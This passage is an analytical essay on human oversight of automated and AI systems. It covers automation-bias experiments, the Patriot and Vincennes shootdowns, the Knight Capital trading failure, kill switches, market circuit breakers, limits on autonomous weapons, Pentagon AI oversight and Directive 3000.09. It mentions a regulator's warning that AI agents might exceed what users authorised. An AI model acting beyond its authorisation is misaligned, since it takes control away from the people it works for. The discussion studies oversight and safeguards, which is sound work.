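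*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Suppose a bank's software decides 5 percent of applications wrongly, and the loan officer catches 30 percent of its errors but overrides 4 percent of its correct decisions. In 1,000 applications, the software makes 50 errors. The officer catches 15 and misses 35, but she also overrides 38 of the 950 correct decisions. The bank ends up with 73 wrong decisions, so her review raises the error rate from 5 percent to 7.3 percent. The table shows the results when one or two of these figures change.

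| Machine's errors (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct outputs overridden (*o*) | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 4% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 4% | 17.2% |

Accurate software produces far more correct outputs than errors, so even a low rate of wrongful overrides adds many mistakes. An officer who catches 80 percent of the accurate software's errors barely improves the results. The original officer would improve the results of software that is wrong 20 percent of the time. A bank could therefore introduce useful review, upgrade its software, and find that the same staff now make the results worse.

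These totals weight both kinds of error equally. In the first row, the officer removes 15 errors but adds 38, which is worthwhile if an uncaught error is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a wrongful override.

### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how often future army officers follow wrong advice. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from a 2022 survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

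Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder. In the timed rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

In each timed round, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong, which made eight treatments in total. In a ninth, the control, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

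The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0 percent), and cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9 percent). These totals include the rounds where the AI was right, about half of them, in which this mistake was impossible. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates estimated with a statistical model are 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets.

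The paper also reports that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1 percent of rounds and the cadets in 44.4 percent, and concludes that the cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion. However, the paper defines following advice as switching to it, so these figures seem to include people who already agreed with the advice. If the advice was correct in only half of the rounds, 45 percent of all rounds is about 90 percent of those with correct advice. The cadets had scored 77 percent in practice, so most of them had probably already given the right answer in those rounds. The experiment is good evidence about how people respond to wrong advice, but it provides little evidence about *o*.

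The public's practice score was 52 percent, hardly better than guessing between two options. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so weak skill may explain some of the public's errors, but the gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores. The cadets also took more account of the adviser's record. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the public's rates were almost the same, 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

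The cadets are students, and officers with years of service might do better or worse. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. Chatbots came into wide use in the three years between the surveys, so the cadets' greater knowledge of AI is partly due to timing. The paper is also inconsistent about how often people changed their answers overall. The figures are 23 percent for the public and 14 percent for the cadets in its tables, but 11.6 and 6.5 percent in its text. The cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of figures, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

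*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 9,000 people. Participants with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer on an AI's advice. The chance rose to 25 percent among people with some background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. That is plausible, but the advice was right or wrong at random, so people who switched less may also have rejected good advice. The survey also had few people at the high end of AI knowledge, since only 25 participants answered both of its quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

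### When the reviewer knows more than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and suggests that the reviewer's skill relative to the machine's matters most. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, and beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better.

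One of these experiments gave people the same kind of help on different tasks, from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. People classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

The review formula gives the minimum share of correct answers these people overrode, or of errors they caught. The AI's error rate was 27 percent in both tasks. For hotel reviews, the final error rate was 31 percent, so people overrode at least 5 percent of the AI's correct answers (0.04/0.73), even if they caught none of its errors. For birds, the final error rate was 10 percent, so they caught at least 63 percent of the AI's errors (0.17/0.27). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

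The results varied widely between experiments, and laboratory tasks may not resemble real work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) deals with a more practical task. If people sued over a debt never respond, a court can order them to pay by default, and reviewers check whether the creditor's papers meet the requirements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven requirements tested.

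| Requirement | AI tool alone | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and legal time limit | 88 | 78 | 87 |
| Debtor's address | 92 | 85 | 89 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 93 | 88 | 92 |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 91 | 90 | 93 |

The tool helped reviewers on all seven requirements, but on six the assisted reviewers were slightly less accurate than the tool alone. They were more accurate only on the last requirement in the table, where reviewers working alone had almost matched the tool. Assisted reviewers also had a slight tendency to accept the tool's wrong recommendations.

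Judges have more experience than most participants in experiments, and more freedom to disagree with a machine's recommendation. Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a score that predicts whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges in one experiment followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time.

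Overriding an algorithm's score is useful only if the judge knows something the score leaves out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that about 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that the other 10 percent did better. According to *Man and machine*, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. These explanations for the difference are tentative because the sample had only 62 judges.

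Reviewers can also change how they use a system over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool and then drifted back toward their earlier practice, which a short trial would have missed. Expertise does not fully protect reviewers either. In a 2020 experiment cited in the same work, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

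Evidence conflicts on whether reviewers reliably catch the worst errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers answering a child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These workers could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, which may explain why they noticed the errors.

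### Patriot and USS Vincennes

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are air-defence systems that can track, identify and fire at incoming aircraft and missiles by themselves, while a person watches and can stop them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare how the two services used them. The army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave so little time to react. Patriot crews trained largely through rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them more reason to trust it.

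In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both cases. Hawley, an army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on its automatic mode.

The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's sensor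 detected the F-18 instead.

The commanders had added a human check, but the officer responsible for it released the missile without realising it. An army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. In some of the Patriot incidents, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

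The navy trained AEGIS crews to rely more on their own judgement. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They had been warned of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

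It is doubtful whether the crew's mistake was algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that the crew rejected the information from AEGIS, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that the crew did not seem to recognise it. Training people to trust AEGIS more would help in the first case, but in the second the crew needed a clearer display or a calmer colleague to read it. The evidence that the navy taught scepticism also comes partly from a 1991 manual, written three years after the disaster.

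Neither case can establish whether crews generally trust machines too much or too little. Researchers picked these cases because people died, and nobody has counted the times Patriot crews rightly held their fire. The nuclear false alarms, including Stanislav Petrov's, are biased the other way because they all ended safely.

Britain's Post Office had years to check its accounting software and still trusted it too much. The software, which did not use AI, was faulty and reported missing money at local branches. These reports led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran the branches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the software's users preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves, despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong.

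### Less time for each case

Time matters most when the number of cases grows faster than the staff. If *n* reviewers each spend *h* hours a day on cases and the system produces *V* cases a day, each case gets an average of *nh*/*V* hours. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases have a total of 216,000 seconds a day to divide among them.

The table shows what happens as volume rises, assuming that a reviewer who spends *t* seconds on a case has a 1 − exp(−*t*/120) chance of catching an error. Each extra second therefore helps a little less than the one before. As in the first example, the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time and reviewers override 4 percent of correct outputs.

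| Cases per day | Time per case | Errors caught | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7 min 12 s | 97% | 3.9% |
| 5,000 | 43 s | 30% | 7.3% |
| 50,000 | 4 s | 4% | 8.6% |

With only four seconds per case, real reviewers would probably accept nearly everything. The override rate would fall to almost zero, and the final error rate would return to about 5 percent. The ten paid reviewers would have almost no effect on the results, but the bank could still say that a person had approved every loan.

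The bank would need 28 reviewers to spend two minutes on each of 5,000 cases. Alternatively, its ten reviewers could spend two minutes on each of the 1,800 cases where the software is least certain. That works if most errors are among those cases, but not if the software is confident when it is wrong, as the US Air Force's experimental targeting program was.

Too few cases can also be a problem. After the Patriot shootdowns, the general in charge of the army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley replies that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and that expecting it of them is unrealistic. Operators who rarely intervene also lose practice, and take longer to understand what is happening when they need to step in.

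### What improves review

The best-supported improvement is to give reviewers evidence that does not come from the machine and have them use it. The child-welfare workers had such evidence, and the more successful judges seem to have chosen it well. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically and verify outputs independently. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that make people think before they accept advice, such as by having them decide before seeing the AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

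The evidence for machine-generated explanations is much weaker, though designers often propose them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. An explanation usually draws on the same data as the recommendation, so it can make a wrong answer more persuasive. A loan officer checking an applicant's stated salary learns more from a payslip than from the software's explanation for accepting the figure.

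More time almost certainly helps up to a point, but few of these experiments isolate its effect. In the aircraft task, people switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the difference can't be attributed to time alone. Extra time also helps little when reviewers have nothing new to look at, which may have been true of several reviewers before the Minab school strike.

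Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. The case for this is mostly logical, because someone who can't say no can't correct anything. But reviewers can use that authority badly, and most of the judges who were free to override the algorithm made its results worse. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No more friendly aircraft were lost to Patriot in that war, but the batteries didn't fire again, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came. Restricting who may approve an action reduces the number of wrongful actions but can increase the number of failures to act when action is needed.

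The evidence for training is promising but thin. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But the academy also selects its students, and the study could not separate the effect of selection from that of teaching. Hawley argues that crews need long practice on difficult cases where the system may be wrong. After 2003 the army added incidents like the shootdowns to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's identifications, but it did not make the training much longer. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

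An organisation can also plant known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Good indirect evidence supports this practice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 picture in 100 did. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a similar finding that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. As a system improves, its remaining errors therefore become harder for reviewers to catch. Planted errors make mistakes less rare, but it is less clear how much they help a lender's or an army's reviewers catch the real ones.

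Planting errors can also measure the reviewers. If a bank plants 100 wrong recommendations and its staff catch 30, then *c* is about 30 percent, give or take 9 percentage points. The bank can estimate *o* the same way, by adding cases whose recommendations it knows to be right. With both figures it can tell whether review reduces errors, and check again after each change to the software. An army can do this in exercises, but in live operations it would need a reliable way to stop a planted target from reaching a weapon.

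## Limits, tests and emergency stops

On the morning of 1 August 2012, senior staff at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, could see unwanted shares piling up in one of its accounts. Nothing in the firm's systems stopped the orders automatically. In about 45 minutes Knight took on positions that eventually cost it more than $460 million.

### What went wrong at Knight Capital

The fault was in a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg, if switched on, would keep sending orders even after the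 customer's order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight added code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, due to open on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The table lists the points where a control would probably have prevented or reduced the loss.

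| When | What happened | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter and did not retest Power Peg | A test of all code left on live servers |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed the eighth server | A second technician to check the work |
| 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Staff received 97 automatic e-mails reading "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted | An alarm that blocks trading until someone clears it |
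| From 9:30 a.m. | The router kept buying and selling for orders that were already complete | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| Seconds later | Unwanted shares passed the account's $2 million limit | A link between the limit and the router |
| Until about 10:15 a.m. | Staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading | A rule on when to disconnect |

The link to the account limit would have acted fastest. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. If these positions grew at an even pace, they grew by nearly $150 million a minute and would have passed the $2 million limit in about one second. The staff's monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

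Their attempted repair made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so flagged orders activated Power Peg there too. If they had disconnected the router first, they would have lost very little money even if they had guessed the cause wrong.

### Order limits, kill switches and staged releases

Knight was already subject to the US market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders with implausible prices or sizes and apparent duplicates. Each year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he had not noticed. Knight paid $12 million, less than 3 percent of what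 the trading error had cost it, to settle the SEC (2013) case, the first under the rule.

A capital limit has to count orders that are still waiting to trade. Let *E* be the value of the positions a firm holds, *U* the value of its unfilled orders, *N* the value of the new order and *K* the limit. The broker should accept the order only if

*E* + *U* + *N* ≤ *K*

Suppose the position limit *K* is $5 million and a faulty program sends ten orders of $1 million before any confirmation comes back. A check that counts only filled orders passes all ten because the recorded position is still zero, while a check that also counts unfilled orders, *U*, stops the sixth. Knight's position limits did not count unfilled orders. Even a well-designed limit does not identify wrong orders, so a faulty program can still lose money until it reaches the limit.

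European Union rules that took effect in 2018 also require firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately on every exchange they use. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one program without stopping the rest. Cancelling orders does not reverse trades, and a faulty program will send new orders unless someone also disconnects it. If Knight's loss grew in proportion to its trading, a complete stop after five minutes would have saved it roughly $400 million.

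The same rules require a firm to set limits on a new algorithm before using it, including how many instruments it may trade and how large its positions may become. This is similar to releasing software in stages, as Knight did when it added its code to a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the exchange's scheme had not opened yet, so the staged release could not show how the servers would handle the scheme's orders, just as CrowdStrike's earlier updates could not reveal the faulty field. A short trial on the opening morning would have been more useful. If orders went to the eight servers at random, the chance that at least one of 30 small trial orders reached the faulty server was 1 − (7/8)³⁰, or about 98 percent.

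Most of these rules predate AI agents but apply to them too. The market access rule covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker's connection, so an order from a customer's agent must pass the same checks as any other. Under the EU's definition, trading is algorithmic if a computer sets details such as price and timing with little or no human involvement, whatever software it uses. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, said in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. In December 2025 it warned that agents might go beyond what their users intended or authorised. The Financial Stability Board's guidance on when an agent needs human approval is not binding.

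Because a language model's answers vary, testing an agent reveals less than testing an ordinary trading program. Firms therefore depend more on limits set in separate code, like those in a shopping agent's mandate.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

A broker's limits can't prevent a crash in which hundreds of firms each sell a reasonable amount. After the crash of May 2010, US exchanges introduced pauses in individual shares and later replaced them with price bands, according to the Federal Register's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). A central processor averages the price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average, as an SEC order in the Federal Register (2024) explains. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the width as 5 percent either side for large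 companies and 10 percent for others. (Very cheap shares have wider bands.)

The LULD Plan sets price bands within which shares can trade. If a large company's shares have an average price of $25, they can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel the offers at that price. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and it can extend the pause by another five.

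The price bands originally doubled in width around the open and the close. In December 2018, Markets Media's *Short Take Limit Up Limit Down for Life* reported that the exchanges wanted to end the doubling at the open for all shares, and at the close for most smaller companies. The SEC approved the change in April 2019. Exchanges have since proposed bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*.

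Because the average moves with the price, the bands stop sudden falls but not steady ones. If a share drops by 1 percent a minute and trades evenly, its five-minute average is only about 2.5 percent above its current price. The price never reaches a 5 percent band, yet the share loses about a quarter of its value in half an hour.

Market-wide halts apply to larger falls, even gradual ones. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC guide for investors, gives the thresholds as falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent stops it for the rest of the day. Until 2013 the thresholds were falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the Dow Jones index, according to the SEC. The Dow's fall of about 9 percent in May 2010 was therefore too small to trigger a halt, but a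 similar fall in the S&P 500 would trigger one now.

### Whether halts calm markets

The 7 percent rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, according to TD Ameritrade, a US broker. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms later concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market, though the exchanges had helped to design the system they were judging. The S&P 500 still closed more than 7 percent down on three of those days, including a 12 percent loss on the 16th. A halt doesn't change the bad news behind a fall, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

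The prospect of a halt could also make investors sell sooner. If trading stops when the market is down 7 percent, an investor who sees it down 6 percent may sell at once for fear of being unable to sell later. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this argument, now known as the magnet effect, in 1994. China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt at 5 percent and closure for the day at 7. On 7 January prices fell 5 percent within a quarter of an hour. After trading resumed, they reached the 7 percent threshold in about a minute, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. The thresholds were unusually close together, which gave investors a strong reason to hurry. But investors also had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency, so the case does not show how much of the selling the rule caused.

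In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used Nasdaq order records to compare shares with and without pauses. Pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased afterwards. Pauses therefore seem better at giving traders time to check information than at calming them. That time is most useful when a faulty program or a false report caused the selling, because traders can then find out that there was no reason to sell.

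Pausing trading in one share can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015 the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value funds that held paused shares, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

### Limits on weapons before launch

A commander can restrict an autonomous weapon much as a firm restricts a new algorithm, by fixing in advance where it may search, for how long, what kinds of object it may attack and how many times. Suppose that armed drones search an area of *A* square kilometres for *T* hours, that five civilian vehicles an hour pass through each square kilometre, and that the software mistakes 1 in 1,000 of them for a target. The expected number of wrong attacks is

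*A* × *T* × 5 × 0.001

Drones that search 100 square kilometres for two hours make one wrong attack on average. Searching 25 square kilometres for half an hour cuts that average to about 0.06 with the same software. If real targets are spread evenly, the drones also find only a sixteenth as many, so a small area works best when the commander already knows roughly where the enemy is.

Restricting the type of target lowers the error rate. A missile that homes in only on air-defence radars will rarely hit a family car, but software that looks for "military vehicles" could easily mistake a civilian lorry for one. A cap on the number of attacks is the closest equivalent to a capital limit, since it bounds the damage even if every other assumption is wrong.

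Air-defence crews also work under a setting that their commanders can change. Under "weapons free", US crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. The effect of these settings depends on clear orders and on the machine's mode. In 2003, an officer told crews to make ready Patriot launchers that were on standby but still in automatic mode, and the launchers fired immediately.

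Target vetting, the check on the intelligence behind a target, could include a similar block. For example, software could block any target whose record nobody had verified in the past year, unless a named officer outside the planning team overrode it. Before the Minab strike, the Pentagon's platform reportedly sent alerts about old intelligence, which senior officers bypassed. An alert protects people only if someone acts on it, as Knight's 97 e-mails also showed. A block might have failed in Minab too if the same senior officers had been able to lift it.

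### Testing, and the Pentagon's ten projects

Setting a limit requires a realistic estimate of how often the system fails, and showing that serious errors are rare takes many tests. If a weapon makes no wrong attacks in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without an error, in conditions like those of real use. A trading firm can replay months of market records overnight, although the replay doesn't show how other traders would have reacted to its trades. An army can't fire 3,000 missiles, so it relies heavily on simulation. Retraining the model can also make earlier test results out of date.

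The Pentagon adopted six tenets for responsible AI in 2021, including testing and oversight, and in 2022 it listed 64 lines of effort to put them into practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviewed its progress. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 were still unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division responsible had filled 3 of its 10 posts. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter, although the 2022 plan, reproduced by StratML, had called for one.

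GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, asking each about one AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes uses that include identifying targets automatically and processing surveillance. Detailed results appear in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
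|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements that matched the tenets | 4 reported none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had established them or begun to |

The four projects that had not identified risks may be safer than the six that had, or their staff may have looked less carefully. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the uncertainty about monitoring. She also said that the tenets came from a memo and were not rules.

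The survey covered less than 3 percent of the Pentagon's AI uses. The Pentagon had reported 378 by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO cautioned that the results can't be generalised. Even in a random sample of ten projects, three uncertain answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The findings on unfilled posts and unfinished work don't depend on this sample and are stronger evidence of weak oversight.

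Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". That is an argument against long tests before fielding, but a weak one against monitoring a system already in use. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that operators need testing and training to understand the conditions in which a system works. Testing is also difficult outside weapons programs. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that an earlier GAO review named early testing and continuous evaluation among six main challenges for federal agencies buying AI. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's October recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

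### Stopping a weapon in combat

An exchange can stop all its traders at once because every order passes through its computer, but an army that stops its own weapons leaves the enemy's running. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 4.5 kilometres in the 15 seconds that a share may spend at the edge of its price band.

Let *p* be the probability that a system is faulty, *H* the harm from letting a faulty system run for another minute, and *D* the harm from switching off a working one for that minute. By the same reasoning as for the threshold on a strike, stopping is better when

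*p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*)

Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. If a minute's pause would have cost it $10,000 in missed business, it should have disconnected the router as soon as the chance of a fault passed 0.1 percent. A ship's captain under missile attack may judge that switching off a working gun would lead to as many deaths as leaving a faulty one on. In that case, the captain should stop the gun only if it is more likely than not to be faulty. Stopping an attacking drone does less harm if it can wait or return, unless troops on the ground are depending on it.

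The order to stop also has to reach the weapon. Enemy jamming can cut the radio link to a drone, so its designers must decide in advance what it does when contact is lost. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can defeat it by jamming, but if it carries on, nobody can call it back, even after a school bus arrives at the target. Fighting in Ukraine has pushed designers toward drones that carry on, locking onto a target and flying the last stretch without a link.

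Limits stored in the weapon still apply when the communications link fails, but some are easier to defeat than others. A limit on area depends on the weapon's position data, which an enemy may be able to falsify. A timer needs no outside signal, so a drone set to shut down after 30 minutes will do so even when jammed. But if civilians enter the area after 10 minutes, they remain exposed to the drone for the other 20.

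## What the law requires of human control, and who answers for errors

A commander who releases a drone for 30 minutes has to judge beforehand whether any attack it makes in that time will be lawful. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, sets conditions that the people who plan and order an attack must meet, whatever weapon they use. It does not require a person to approve each shot.

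The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, states these rules most fully. The United States has not ratified it but accepts that all three rules bind its forces.

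Better recognition software helps mainly with distinction. Even if software identifies a lorry as carrying rockets with complete certainty, striking it may be unlawful if it is parked outside a crowded clinic. The law gives no number for "excessive" civilian harm, because the answer depends on what destroying the lorry would achieve that day. A commander can judge this in advance only if the weapon operates in a small enough area, and for a short enough time, that the answer is unlikely to change. Anews explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that this makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians.

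Whether a precaution counts as feasible depends on the time and information available. A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds, while the planners of the Minab school strike had days to check their records.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper from 2018 explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they do not have to control it by hand or approve each target. Campaigners want a stricter standard, meaningful human control, under which people would have to understand,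 direct and answer for a system's use of force. States have not agreed on what this standard would require in practice.

The directive requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, developers must test it again. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three before its use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

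Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. These include supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A single human choice can therefore cover a whole column of tanks. The directive also does not cover cyber operations or systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not apply to the Maven Smart System, even though Maven's recommendations influence what people attack.

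A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV. The deadline fell in September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

The Pentagon is planning a headquarters for the weapons that the directive governs. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large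 numbers.

The president can create the command under existing law, according to the National Law Review, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation. A Senate defence bill would set up a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. None of these published plans would change who must approve an attack, but they would give the Pentagon's understaffed AI oversight office more weapons to oversee.

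### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can set stricter limits by contract than the directive does. Anthropic's terms for military users barred the use of its language model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The limits were already in place in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

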